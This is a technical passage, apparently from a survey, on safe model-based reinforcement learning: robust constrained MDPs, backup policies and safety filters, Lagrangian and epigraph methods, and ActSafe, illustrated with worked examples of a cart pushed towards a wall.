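The planner can therefore use dynamic programming, which builds the solution from the values of later states. If k were constant but unknown, the equation for these values would be wrong, because the position alone would not contain everything the planner needs. For example, at position 1.2 the equation would use a strength of 0.8 for the way back, although the cart can only have reached 1.2 with a strength of 1.2.

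### How hard it is to keep the correlations

For finite problems, finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard if the set of models is not rectangular. This means that probably no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports this even for convex sets bounded by flat faces. Approximating the return closely does not help much, because the time needed would still grow faster than any polynomial in the problem size and the number of digits of accuracy.

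The difficulty comes entirely from the choice of model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the construction behind the hardness proof, in which the agent has only one action and linear constraints tie together the transitions in different states. The paper points out that the proof relies on having many of these constraints. The proof therefore does not settle how hard the problem is for the sets the paper studies, which have a single overall limit on how far the model may deviate.

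Another way to keep some correlation is to let a few shared factors determine all the transitions. The 2023 paper counted such sets among the easy ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that checking a fixed policy is NP-hard even with one shared factor, which may have many components. The original papers on these sets had claimed that this check was tractable.

An engineer can still check a cart with one unknown strength by simulating the policy at 41 values of k between 0.8 and 1.2. This takes almost no time and gives the right answer for the round trip. With ten unknown parameters and ten values each, it would take ten billion simulations, so for larger problems the engineer needs to test a limited sample of models instead.

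The stepwise version of HAMBO can combine the worst predictions of different networks, as the band can, and its bounds were always lower than those of the committed version. The committed version keeps each network's predictions together, which makes it less likely to refuse a safe policy, and Rothfuss and colleagues prefer it. But its bound covers only five models, so it can approve an unsafe policy if the real system behaves worse than all of them.

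## Finding a backup policy and filtering actions

An agent that rejects an unsafe policy still has to run something. The safest policy its model allows is the one with the lowest pessimistic cost, which solves a min–max problem:

min over π of ( max over η of C(π, μ + β·σ·η) )

If this value is low enough, the policy can serve as a backup policy. The search ignores the reward, so the backup may be useless for the task. For example, the safest policy for a car is often to stay parked. A separate main policy therefore pursues the reward, and a safety filter changes its actions only when they would leave the backup unable to keep the system safe.

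### Why the search can go round in circles

In optimistic exploration, π and η both raise the reward, so a standard planner can treat them as a single combined action. Here π lowers the cost and η raises it, so, as Curi points out, this is no longer a standard reinforcement learning problem. A standard planner needs a fixed simulator, but π and η are each part of the simulator in which the other learns. Every update to one changes the other's task and makes cost estimates from earlier simulated runs outdated.

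Suppose a car's policy passes an obstacle on the left. η learns to make the car drift right, into the obstacle. Passing on the right is safer against that drift, so the policy switches sides. Then η learns to make the car drift left, and the policy switches back. Stopping or staying far from the obstacle would be safe against both drifts, but training may never converge to either.

The usual method is gradient descent on π with gradient ascent on η. It can fail even on the function f(x, y) = x·y, where one learner picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. At x = 0 the product is zero whatever y is, and at any other x the opponent can make it positive. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With a step size of 0.5, both learners update at once:

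x ← x − 0.5·y

y ← y + 0.5·x

| Step | x | y | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | 1.95 |

The pair (x, y) circles the solution and moves about 12 per cent further away at every step. A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it. If the learners take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the distance stays bounded, but the pair keeps circling and returns close to its starting point after about 12 rounds.

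The updates do not always cycle. If f also contains the terms x²/2 − y²/2, the same updates bring the pair about 29 per cent closer to the solution at every step. Nobody knows in advance which case a pair of neural networks will resemble.

Training the opponent fully before each change to the policy helps. If y has to stay between −1 and 1, as η does, the best y is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The first learner then minimises |x|, which gradient descent can do with shrinking steps. For policies, however, training the opponent fully means solving a reinforcement learning problem for η after every update to π. A precaution that takes less computation is to save copies of π during training and check each one against a newly trained η, since the check is a standard problem once π is fixed.

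### RH-UCRL and its external adversary

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related min–max problem. They wanted a policy that earns a high reward even when conditions such as the road surface or the car's load change in the worst possible way. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL (robust H-UCRL), represents these changes by an external adversary, a policy π̄ that picks a disturbance ā at each step:

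s′ = f(s, a, ā) + ω

This adversary's disturbance ā acts on the real system, so the engineers have to actually change the braking surface during training, whereas the imagined action η exists only in simulation. The effect of η shrinks as the model improves, but more data do not weaken the effect of ā.

For any pair of policies, η gives two estimates of the reward return:

J⁺(π, π̄) = max over η of J(π, π̄, μ + β·σ·η)

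J⁻(π, π̄) = min over η of J(π, π̄, μ + β·σ·η)

If the model is calibrated, the true return lies between them. Each episode then has three steps:

1. Choose πₙ to maximise the lowest value of J⁺(π, π̄) that any adversary π̄ can reach.
2. Choose π̄ₙ to minimise J⁻(πₙ, π̄).
3. Run πₙ and π̄ₙ together on the real system, add the data and refit the model.

At the end, RH-UCRL returns the πₙ with the highest J⁻(πₙ, π̄ₙ). The agent uses optimistic estimates to find policies that might be robust, and the adversary then uses pessimistic estimates to find disturbances that might defeat them. Only the first step has learners with opposite goals, and η is chosen there to raise the agent's return. In the second step, η and π̄ are both chosen to lower the return of a fixed policy, so a standard planner can optimise them together.

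The regret of an episode is now the best robust policy's worst-case return minus that of πₙ, both under the true dynamics. It is at most J⁺(πₙ, π̄ₙ) − J⁻(πₙ, π̄ₙ). This bound holds because the agent chose πₙ optimistically, so J⁺ is at least the best robust policy's worst-case return, and the adversary chose π̄ₙ pessimistically, so J⁻ is at most the worst-case return of πₙ. As σ shrinks, the two estimates get closer. For Gaussian processes with commonly used kernels, the average regret approaches zero if the horizon is fixed.

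The number of episodes this takes is another matter. To guarantee a policy within ε of the best, the proof requires

N / (β^(2H)·I_N) ≥ 16·L_r²·H³·C^(2H) / ε²

where I_N measures how hard the system is to learn, as in the bound for H-UCRL, and L_r is the steepness of the reward. The constant C (not the cost return here) depends on the steepness of the dynamics, σ and the policies. It equals 2 if the dynamics merely preserve distances, σ is flat and both policies are constant. Even then, with β = L_r = ε = 1 and a horizon of ten steps, N has to be about 17 billion times I_N. The proof also assumes that the agent solves the min–max problem in the first step exactly. And since RH-UCRL has no cost budget and runs harmful disturbances on purpose, it offers no protection during learning.

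Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on six simulated robots, with five runs per method. The adversary pushed on parts of the robot's body. RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, and two earlier robust methods, RARL and RAP, trained for 1,000. The researchers then tested each policy against a newly trained adversary, as in the earlier pendulum test. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall, and on the pendulum only its policy passed. No method had the best average return on every robot. The worst-case returns may be overestimates, because the new adversary may have missed a more damaging attack.

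In another test the adversary could set the robot's mass, which for most robots ranged from a thousandth of the normal value to twice the normal value. RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant across masses on every robot except Walker, a two-legged one. The pendulum results show why pessimism matters in the second step. When the adversary instead averaged over the model's uncertainty, it quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent did badly at other masses. In a third test, the robot carried out a blend of 70 per cent the agent's action and 30 per cent the adversary's. Simpler variants of RH-UCRL did better in this test than they had against outside forces. Curi and colleagues suggest that, because the agent and the adversary shared one action space, the agent explored enough for both policies to learn.

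### How the filter chooses an action

The confidence-based safety filter of 2022 has no external adversary. Its opponent is η itself. Curi and colleagues first learn a backup policy by descent on π and ascent on η, entirely in simulation. The same training gives a critic for V⁺(s), the backup's pessimistic cost from each state. They train the main policy separately, for reward, with any method they like. The filter then works online:

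```
given: μ, σ, β, a main policy, a backup policy,
       the backup's pessimistic cost V⁺ and a threshold ξ

at each step of the real run:
    observe the state s
    if V⁺(s) > ξ:
        execute the backup policy's action
    otherwise:
        a_main ← the main policy's action in s
        find the action a nearest to a_main for which
            max over e in [−1, 1]^p of E[V⁺(μ + β·σ·e + noise)] ≤ ξ
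        execute a
```

In the last test, μ and σ depend on s and the candidate action a. The filter checks whether the backup policy could still take over safely after this action, even under the worst plausible model error. If the main policy's action passes, the filter leaves it unchanged.

If the backup policy satisfies the drift condition, meaning that its worst-case expected V⁺ never rises while the system is safe, at least one action always passes the filter. This is because the backup's own action, taken from a state with V⁺(s) ≤ ξ, leads to an expected V⁺ of at most ξ. Curi and colleagues prove that the filtered policy is K-step δ-safe from every such state if the drift condition holds, the model is calibrated, and the threshold ξ is below the limit that separates safe from unsafe states.

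The online search is short because V⁺ already accounts for everything after the next state. At each step, the filter needs only one real action and one imagined action, whereas earlier predictive filters had to optimise a whole sequence.

But the filter allows more risk than the backup alone, because it may let the main policy raise the expected value of V⁺ to ξ at every step, whereas the backup tends to lower V⁺. Suppose again that the minimum of V⁺ is −1, the limit for safe states is −0.9, and ξ = −0.99. If the backup stays in control from a state at ξ, the chance of ever reaching the limit is at most 10 per cent. With the filter, the 10 per cent bound applies separately to each approved action, so the bound for ten actions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. To lower the bound to roughly 10 per cent over 1,000 actions, the designer would have to set ξ only 0.00001 above the minimum. The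 real risk may be far lower than these bounds, and Curi and colleagues suggest treating ξ as a tuning parameter. A smaller ξ makes the system safer, but the filter intervenes more often.

### The cart at the wall

The cart from the earlier examples has the plausible models s + a + 0.2·|a|·η, and the wall is at position 2. Standing still is a safe backup because the uncertainty is zero when a = 0, so a cart anywhere in front of the wall stays where it is. The filter can therefore certify every position up to 2.

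Suppose the cart is at s = 1.2 and the main policy proposes a full push, a = 1. In the worst case the cart would end at 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, beyond the wall, so the filter looks for the nearest action with

1.2 + 1.2·a ≤ 2

and cuts the push to a = 0.67 (exactly two thirds). If the true strength of a push is 1.1, the cart moves to 1.93. Should the main policy propose another full push, the filter cuts it to 0.06. The gap to the wall shrinks to a twelfth of its size at each step, but the cart never crosses.

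Standing still is an option only because this cart has no momentum. A car moving at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if the worst plausible deceleration is 4 metres per second squared. A filter that checked only the next position would intervene too late. V⁺ has to include the whole braking manoeuvre, so the car must start braking at least 50 metres before the barrier. If more data raise the worst plausible deceleration to 8, the stopping distance falls to 25 metres and the filter can wait longer before overriding the main policy.

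### Tests of the filter

Curi and colleagues tested the filter on aircraft pitch control and the speed-limited Half-Cheetah. Each experiment ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with an ensemble of five neural networks as the model. At every step, a sampling method searched for the filtered action in five rounds of 1,000 samples. These are few samples for searching over the 17 components of η on Half-Cheetah, so an action could pass the filter because the search had missed its worst outcome.

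They compared the filter with three other methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, ignored the constraint. A Lagrangian method built on SAC added the cost to the objective with a weight that it adjusted during training. Safe-CEM is a model-based planner that takes constraints into account.

In pitch control, only the filter avoided every violation, and its returns were comparable to those of the other methods. On Half-Cheetah, both the filter and Safe-CEM avoided violations, with returns slightly below those of SAC and the Lagrangian method. The filter had higher returns than Safe-CEM. Curi and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the backup. The robot stops if it does nothing, whereas the aircraft needs active control to stay within its limit, so a learned backup matters much more in pitch control.

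For the first ten episodes, a random policy collected the data for the model, so the filter had 10,000 transitions before it was first used. The method could not have prevented violations during those episodes. The random policy was safe in both tasks, but only from the given starting states.

### Learned filters since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to make filters easier to learn in larger systems. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses no opponent and treats high model uncertainty as a kind of failure. In simulation, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the system is safe and the ensemble's uncertainty stays below a threshold. If either condition fails, it receives a large penalty and the run ends. Training the filter is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem,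 although the main policy's proposals make the simulator rather unpredictable.

Dyna-SAuR filters actions with a neural network instead of searching for a safe action under a worst-case test. The network outputs a vector u, which sets a flat boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. The direction of u sets which side is allowed, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how much the filter forbids. The filter then picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. With the cart's single action, u = −1/6 gives the rule a ≤ 2/3, the same limit as at position 1.2. A small penalty on the length of u discourages needless restrictions. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked but the main policy received less reward.

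Dyna-SAuR was tested with ten random seeds on a cart with a pole on it, which had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and on Walker, which has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three comparison methods, and at most one failure per seed on the cart. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart and matched a Lagrangian method's on Walker. A similar model-based learner without a filter had a higher return in both tasks. Like the 2022 filter, Dyna-SAuR starts from data that another method has to collect.

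A worst-case filter would let a car with unknown tyres drive around an empty airfield, because every plausible outcome is harmless, whereas Dyna-SAuR would keep the car out of the uncertain region even so. Where the model is confident, Dyna-SAuR ignores the small errors that η could accumulate over a run, so its safety depends on the model being accurate there. Eisele and colleagues checked this accuracy only by experiment. For a robot that can tolerate a rare fall, the simpler training seems worth the loss of the guarantee.

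*FAITH* (2026) also drops the dynamics model. It learns a safety critic from stored transitions, and a backup actor supplies the least harmful next action for the critic's targets. If no action passes the critic's test, the filter prioritises lower harm. The paper describes the test as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, partly because discounting changes the quantity the critic learns.

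The main policy can also be trained with the filter switched on. A cart policy trained without the filter may rely on full pushes that the filter will never allow. *FAITH* trains its main policy on reward alone, using filtered runs. *SAFTER* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 and 2025 that filtering during training helps a policy allow for the filter's corrections and learn from less data. *SAFTER* differentiates through the filter, so each policy update accounts for how the correction will change the action. It also describes RLBUS, a 2025 method that learns a neural backup policy to enlarge the region the filter can certify.

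### When no backup exists, and what a filter leaves undone

The method needs a backup policy that is safe under every plausible model, and no such policy exists if the set of models is too wide. Suppose the cart's band had a half-width of 1.5 everywhere instead of 0.2·|a|. Under the worst model, the cart would move 0.5 towards the wall at every step, even with a full push away from it. From position 0 it would reach the wall in four steps, and no policy could do better. V⁺ would then be above ξ everywhere, so the filter would always run the backup, with no certificate that it is safe. Curi names this as a limitation of the approach and leaves open how to find tighter sets. More data would narrow the band, but the agent has no certified safe way to collect it.

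A filter also does little to help the main policy explore. The certified region grows only if the agent gathers data near the region's edge, and a main policy that follows the mean prediction may not go there. Dyna-SAuR's return on Walker was good at first but then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not efficiently expand the region of confident predictions in systems with many state variables, and they suggest adding active exploration.

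The filter also chooses the nearest certified action, which may be poor for the task. If a car's main policy heads straight for an obstacle, the smallest safe change may be to brake a little harder at each step until the car stops in front of it. Steering around the obstacle could be just as safe and earn far more reward, but the filter does not choose it because it changes the proposed action more.

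## Maximising reward under a worst-case cost limit

A safety filter corrects the main policy only one action at a time. Alternatively, the planner can include the cost limit from the start and search for the policy with the highest reward among those whose pessimistic cost stays within that limit. This problem is harder than any of the earlier ones with the imagined action η, and harder still if the agent should also explore.

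| Problem | Who optimises what | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic exploration | π and η both raise the reward return J | Standard planner |
| Safety check | η raises the cost return C of a fixed π | Standard planner, but a missed maximum voids the certificate |
| Backup policy | π lowers C, η raises it | Alternating training of π and η, which may cycle |
| Reward with a worst-case cost limit | π raises J and keeps C within d, η raises C | Constrained planner with a search for η inside it |
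| The same, with optimistic exploration | π and one imagined action raise J, a second imagined action raises C | As above, with the first imagined action added to the planner's own |

### One policy in two simulated systems

With the reward evaluated in the mean model, the task is:

maximise J(π, μ) over policies π, subject to C⁺(π) ≤ d

In the search for a backup policy, π and η optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and they act in the same simulated system. Here, J and C⁺ come from different systems, so the planner cannot get both from a single simulation.

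In the cart example, the reward and the cost are both the cart's final position, the budget of 2 is the position of the wall, and a push of size a moves the cart between 0.8·a and 1.2·a. A designer should assume weak pushes (η = −1) to be cautious about the reward, but strong pushes (η = +1) to be cautious about the cost.

Suppose the policy makes the same push, a, at both steps. In the worst case the cart ends at 2.4·a, so the largest safe push is 0.83, which takes the cart to 1.67 in the mean model. A policy that reacts to the observed position can do better. It first makes a full push, which takes the cart to a position s between 0.8 and 1.2. It then makes a push of (2 − s)/1.2, or a full push if that is smaller. Even in the worst case the cart stops at the wall. In the mean model the first push takes the cart to 1.0, and a second push of 0.83 takes it to 1.83.

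An optimistic planner would not notice this improvement. With η = +1, both policies end at 2.0, so they look equally good.

If η is fixed at +1 for the cost and the two simulations run side by side, the planner can choose an unsafe policy that passes the cost test. In the cost simulation, the cart is always at 1.2 after a full first push. A policy that makes a gentle push from 1.2 and a full push from 1.0 therefore passes the test, and it reaches 2.0 in the mean model. But if the first push has average strength and the second is strong, the cart ends at 2.2, beyond the wall.

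### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price λ ≥ 0. Under known dynamics f, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π, f) − λ·(C(π, f) − d)

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L also maximises the expected sum of r − λ·c. Because r − λ·c is a single reward in a single system, a standard planner can find this policy. A Lagrangian method alternates between improving π and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ when the cost is below the budget.

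The cart shows what can go wrong on the way. If η stays at +1 for the cost and the policy makes two equal pushes of between 0 and 1, then

L = 2·a − λ·(2.4·a − 2)

If λ is below 0.83, the best choice is a full push, which ends at 2.4 in the worst case. If λ is slightly above 0.83, the best choice is to stand still. At exactly 0.83, all pushes from 0 to 1 give the same value, so even the correct λ does not single out a = 0.83. As the method adjusts λ around this value, the policy can jump between a full push and no push.

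If the cart makes full pushes in five runs out of six and stands still in the sixth, its average worst-case cost is 2 and its average reward is 1.67. This satisfies a budget on the expected cost, but a method that alternates between the two policies exceeds the budget in most episodes. An agent that has to be safe throughout learning therefore cannot run every policy that a Lagrangian method produces during training.

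### When the price gives the right answer

The constrained problem is to find the highest J among policies within the budget. A Lagrangian method solves the dual problem, which is to find the highest L for each λ and then take the lowest of these values. This dual value is never below the highest J within the budget, and the difference between them is the duality gap. If the gap is positive, then even at the best λ, the highest L is greater than the J of any policy within the budget.

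For ordinary CMDPs, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that there is no duality gap for a general class of policies. This is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The result holds because an agent can mix policies. If it picks one of two policies by a coin flip at the start of each run, its expected reward and cost are the averages of theirs. Under one known model, a single policy that randomises its actions in each state can achieve the same averages. Results of this kind usually require at least one policy that stays strictly within the budget.

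The 2019 result holds only approximately for neural networks, which cannot represent every policy, and only if the networks are flexible enough. According to the same paper, a zero gap does not mean that the problem can always be solved. It means that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original problem, but the planner still has to find the policy that maximises L for each λ.

The proof fails when the constraint has to hold for every model in a set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with one uncertain number. An agent earns 1 for each step in state 0 but must spend a minimum amount of discounted time in state 1. In state 0 it can stay or try to move to state 1, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From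 state 1 it always returns to state 0. The worst-case probability for the reward is 0.75, because the agent then leaves state 0 most often, but for the constraint it is 0.25, because the agent then reaches state 1 least often.

The example cannot be satisfied with the numbers printed in the paper, because it requires a constraint value of 1 and the paper's formulas give at most 0.222 with γ = 0.5. With a requirement of 0.1, the example does show a duality gap. The best policy that meets the requirement has a worst-case reward of 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755.

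To see why the gap is this size, suppose the agent decides once, at the start of each run, either to attempt the move at every opportunity (45 per cent of runs) or never to attempt it. This mixture meets the requirement and earns exactly 1.755. A policy that randomised at every step could do as well if the success probability were known, but no such policy can match the mixture under success probabilities of both 0.25 and 0.75 at once. The gap therefore depends on which policies the agent may use, and Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of zero gap for a different class. The loss in this example is under 2 per cent. The counterexample removes the guarantee but does not show that Lagrangian methods do badly in practice, and Ma and colleagues note that such a method might still converge to the best policy.

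Their own algorithm improves the constraint value when the policy violates the constraint and the reward otherwise, without using a Lagrange multiplier. It keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. It converges quickly, but only up to an error that grows with the distance between the models in the set. This error affects both the constraint and the reward, and an earlier version of the paper left it out. The error is a serious limitation for a cautious agent at the start of learning, when the set is widest.

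### Conflicting gradients and a withdrawn guarantee

Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, a planner may not find the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, studied problems with finitely many states and actions, where the agent minimises one worst-case cost while keeping others within limits. Most planners change the policy in small steps along a gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. In their example, one model is worst for the objective and another is worst for the constraint. A small policy change that helps the objective under the first model harms the constraint under the second by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel and the planner stops at a poor policy.

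The loss can be large. For any discount factor γ, there is a problem in which the planner gets stuck at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the minimum. With γ = 0.9, this is about 1.7 when returns range from 0 to 10. The conflict cannot cause the planner to get stuck under a single model, because the weighted sum of objective and constraint is then an ordinary return.

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the gradients by using the epigraph form. In terms of reward, the planner sets a target y and asks whether any policy satisfies

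max( y − J(π), C⁺(π) − d ) ≤ 0

The first term is the shortfall in reward and the second is the excess cost. For a given target y, the planner reduces whichever is larger, so it follows only one gradient at a time. It raises the target if it finds a policy that meets both the target and the cost limit, and lowers it otherwise. Each step halves the search interval, so the target converges to the highest reward that a safe policy can reach.

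For the cart with two equal pushes, a target of 1.8 is too high because the larger of the two terms is smallest at a = 0.86, where both are 0.07 above zero. A target of 1.6 is achievable because both terms are 0.04 below zero at a = 0.82. Repeatedly halving the interval between these targets leads to a target of 1.67 and a = 0.83. Unlike the Lagrangian, this method singles out the right push.

The reformulation is correct and has the same optimum as the original problem. But the 2024 paper's claim to have the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy was wrong. The proof needed the inner problem to have no poor local minima, and an erratum now states that this step fails and that the paper's main result is incorrect.

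Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. They constructed a problem with three states, two actions and two models in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so it is a local minimum. Shifting towards the better action in one state lowers the cost under the first model but raises it by more under the second, and in another state the reverse happens. Both models give this policy the same cost, so an increase under either one raises the maximum, and taking the maximum therefore does not remove the conflict between them. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also contains a robust problem with such a local minimum.

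A better algorithm might escape these traps, but probably not always quickly. In the 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a finite list of models can be NP-hard, even though evaluating any one policy is easy. For rectangular sets, such as the band, they prove that even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard when there are many cost functions. That proof leaves open how hard the problem is with one reward and one budget.

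In the search for a backup policy, gradient descent approaches the best policy if the uncertainty set is rectangular and there is only one cost. This also requires finitely many states and actions, a policy stored as a table of probabilities, a nonzero chance of starting in every state, and the exact worst case at every update. The proof relies on the same actions being better under each worst-case model. This no longer holds with a separate reward, because reward and cost can depend on different models. So the guarantee for minimising a cost does not carry over to maximising a reward under a cost limit, even in small problems.

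The erratum does not affect the 2024 experiments, which used randomly generated problems with five constraints and ten random seeds. The epigraph algorithm found policies that met the constraints and had a low objective cost in all three settings: a list of five models, a rectangular set around one model, and a single known model. The Lagrangian method failed to meet the constraints in some settings. The epigraph algorithm's success suggests that bad local minima may be rare in random problems, but a designer cannot tell in advance whether a particular problem has one.

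### From LAMBDA to ActSafe

Researchers working with larger systems have used constrained planners without such guarantees. LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), learns a model from the agent's observations, such as camera images, and starts from random behaviour or existing data. It simulates short runs from states in the data, estimates their reward and cost with separate critics, and updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for exceeding the limit. According to As and colleagues, such a method does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit during optimisation, and LAMBDA does not specifically try to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe.

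ActSafe, their own 2024 algorithm, addresses both points by dividing learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and gathers data where its model is most uncertain, running only policies it considers safe. In the second, it maximises the reward over the larger set of safe policies that the first stage produced.

In the first stage, the agent solves

maximise E[ sum of ‖σ(s, π(s))‖ over the run ] over π in the safe set and over plausible models

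Here ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the epistemic uncertainty. The agent is optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about cost, so it simulates the same policy under two different models. It selects each model through the imagined actions η, choosing one η to take the run through the most uncertain states and another to produce the highest cost.

### Why optimism about reward is not enough

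An optimistic agent explores only where it might find more reward, but the data it needs to certify a better policy may lie elsewhere. Suppose a car can earn a reward of 5 by driving on a dry lane. Driving fast on a wet lane would earn 10, but the car has little data about wet roads, so the pessimistic cost is above the budget. Driving slowly on the wet lane is already certified as safe, but it earns at most 4 under any plausible model.

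An agent that is optimistic about reward takes the dry lane every time, since 5 is more than 4, so it never learns how well the wet road grips. The fast drive therefore stays forbidden, however optimistic the agent is about it. Thompson sampling has the same weakness. ActSafe's first stage sends the car slowly down the wet lane because σ is large there. The data narrow the band, the pessimistic cost of the fast drive falls, and if the wet road grips well enough, the fast drive enters the safe set.

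The drawback is that the agent may explore many things irrelevant to the task. If a third lane leads nowhere but has an unknown surface, ActSafe explores it too, as long as it can do so safely.

### How the safe set grows

In the theoretical version, the safe set starts with policies that the designer knows to be safe. After each episode, ActSafe adds a policy π if the set already contains some policy π′ with

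C⁺(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

The agent computes C⁺ over the models that fit all the bands so far. D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the cost can rise if the agent switches from π′ to π. With Δ as the distance between the actions of the two policies in a state, D is the expected sum, over a run of π′, of

min(L_c·Δ, 2·C_max) + H·C_max·min(L_f·Δ/σ_w, 1)

C_max is the largest cost of one step, L_c and L_f limit how steeply the cost and the dynamics can change, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term accounts for the different cost of the new action. The second accounts for a different next state, which could affect the cost of every later step. It includes the noise because two next states are hard to tell apart when the change in action moves the next state by much less than the noise does.

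Under this rule, learning about known policies makes new ones available. As the agent collects data, C⁺(π′) falls towards the true cost of π′, which leaves more of the budget for D. But the rule is too strict to use directly. In a run of 50 steps with C_max = L_c = L_f = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, if π′ leaves 0.2 of the budget unused, the new policy's actions can differ from those of π′ by only eight millionths in every state. D also averages over runs under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. As and colleagues use the rule to prove their theorem, but acknowledge that the rule is generally difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces.

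### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes the norm bound B and a safe starting policy. It also assumes that the dynamics and the cost have limited steepness, that all policies are continuous, and that the noise is Gaussian, independent between steps and equally large everywhere.

With probability at least 1 − δ, two guarantees then hold. First, C(πₙ, f) ≤ d in every episode, which is the strict form of the safety requirement. Second, after enough episodes the agent can find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a reachable set. This set contains every policy the agent could certify as safe in K rounds of expansion if it knew the cost of each policy to within ε. As with SafeOpt, a better policy may exist outside this set if no chain of small safe changes leads to it.

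The safety half of the proof starts from the initial policies, which are safe by assumption. If π′ is safe to extend from, its true cost is at most C⁺(π′), and the true cost of π exceeds that of π′ by at most D(π, π′). The sum of these two bounds is within the budget, so π is also safe.

The second half needs the first stage to last for n* episodes, where n* has to be large enough that

n* / (γ·β⁴) ≥ (K + 1)·H⁶·A / ε²

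Here γ is the maximum information gain, and A depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the largest possible cost and reward. The horizon appears only to the sixth power, whereas the regret bound for H-UCRL grows exponentially with it. The improvement comes from the Gaussian noise, which lets the proof measure how much the distributions of next states overlap instead of tracking an error as it grows over a whole run.

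The required n* is still far too large for any experiment. With one state variable, ten steps, one expansion and every other constant set to 1, it must be at least 46 million times γ·β⁴. As and colleagues state that theirs is the first result to combine safety with a finite number of episodes for model-based learning in continuous spaces. This describes the result's value better than any particular n* does.

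### What the practical versions change

The practical versions replace the expansion rule with a direct test. A policy may run if its pessimistic cost under the current band is at most d:

maximise the expected sum of ‖σ‖, subject to C⁺(π) ≤ d

As and colleagues describe the resulting set as a smaller, more conservative version of the theoretical one. This does not seem to follow from the definitions, since a policy can have a low pessimistic cost without being close to any previously certified policy. A policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit is still safe if the model is calibrated, but the proof of near-optimality applies to the theoretical set.

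The more important changes are to C⁺. For small systems, ActSafe uses a Gaussian process and an online planner. The planner simulates each sequence of actions several times, drawing every next state at random using μ and σ. It treats the highest-cost run as the worst case and subtracts a large penalty if that run exceeds the budget. Random errors partly cancel over a run, so this usually underestimates the worst case. If the cart makes twenty full pushes, the worst case is 24, but the furthest of ten random runs ends at about 20.7 on average. The gap widens with longer runs, so a policy can pass this test even though its C⁺, as defined in the theory, exceeds the budget.

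For control from camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and adds a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the cost of each step, instead of searching for a worst model. Earlier work showed that a suitable multiple makes the total a pessimistic estimate, but As and colleagues treat the multiple as a parameter to tune.

This version also replaces the Lagrangian with a logarithmic barrier. Instead of paying a price for cost, the planner maximises

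J + κ·log(d − C⁺)

where κ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as C⁺ approaches d, so a planner that starts inside the budget has a reason to stay there. For the cart with two equal pushes, κ = 0.1 gives a push of 0.78 and κ = 0.01 gives 0.828, just below the limit of 0.833. The solver is guaranteed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit if its estimates of the values and gradients are unbiased. As and colleagues say that they cannot formally satisfy this condition.

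The second stage also differs from the theorem, which is about the policy with the highest reward in its worst plausible model. The practical algorithm looks for the highest reward in the best plausible model. The image-based version has no safe policy to start from, and its agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues argue that this corresponds to a period of supervised testing, and that no one can expect a network with random weights to be safe.

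### How ActSafe performed

The tests with Gaussian processes were the closest to the theory. On a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart-pole that had to stay near the centre, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the mean model was unsafe on both tasks, as was OPAX, which seeks uncertainty without a cost limit. ActSafe earned less reward afterwards than either.

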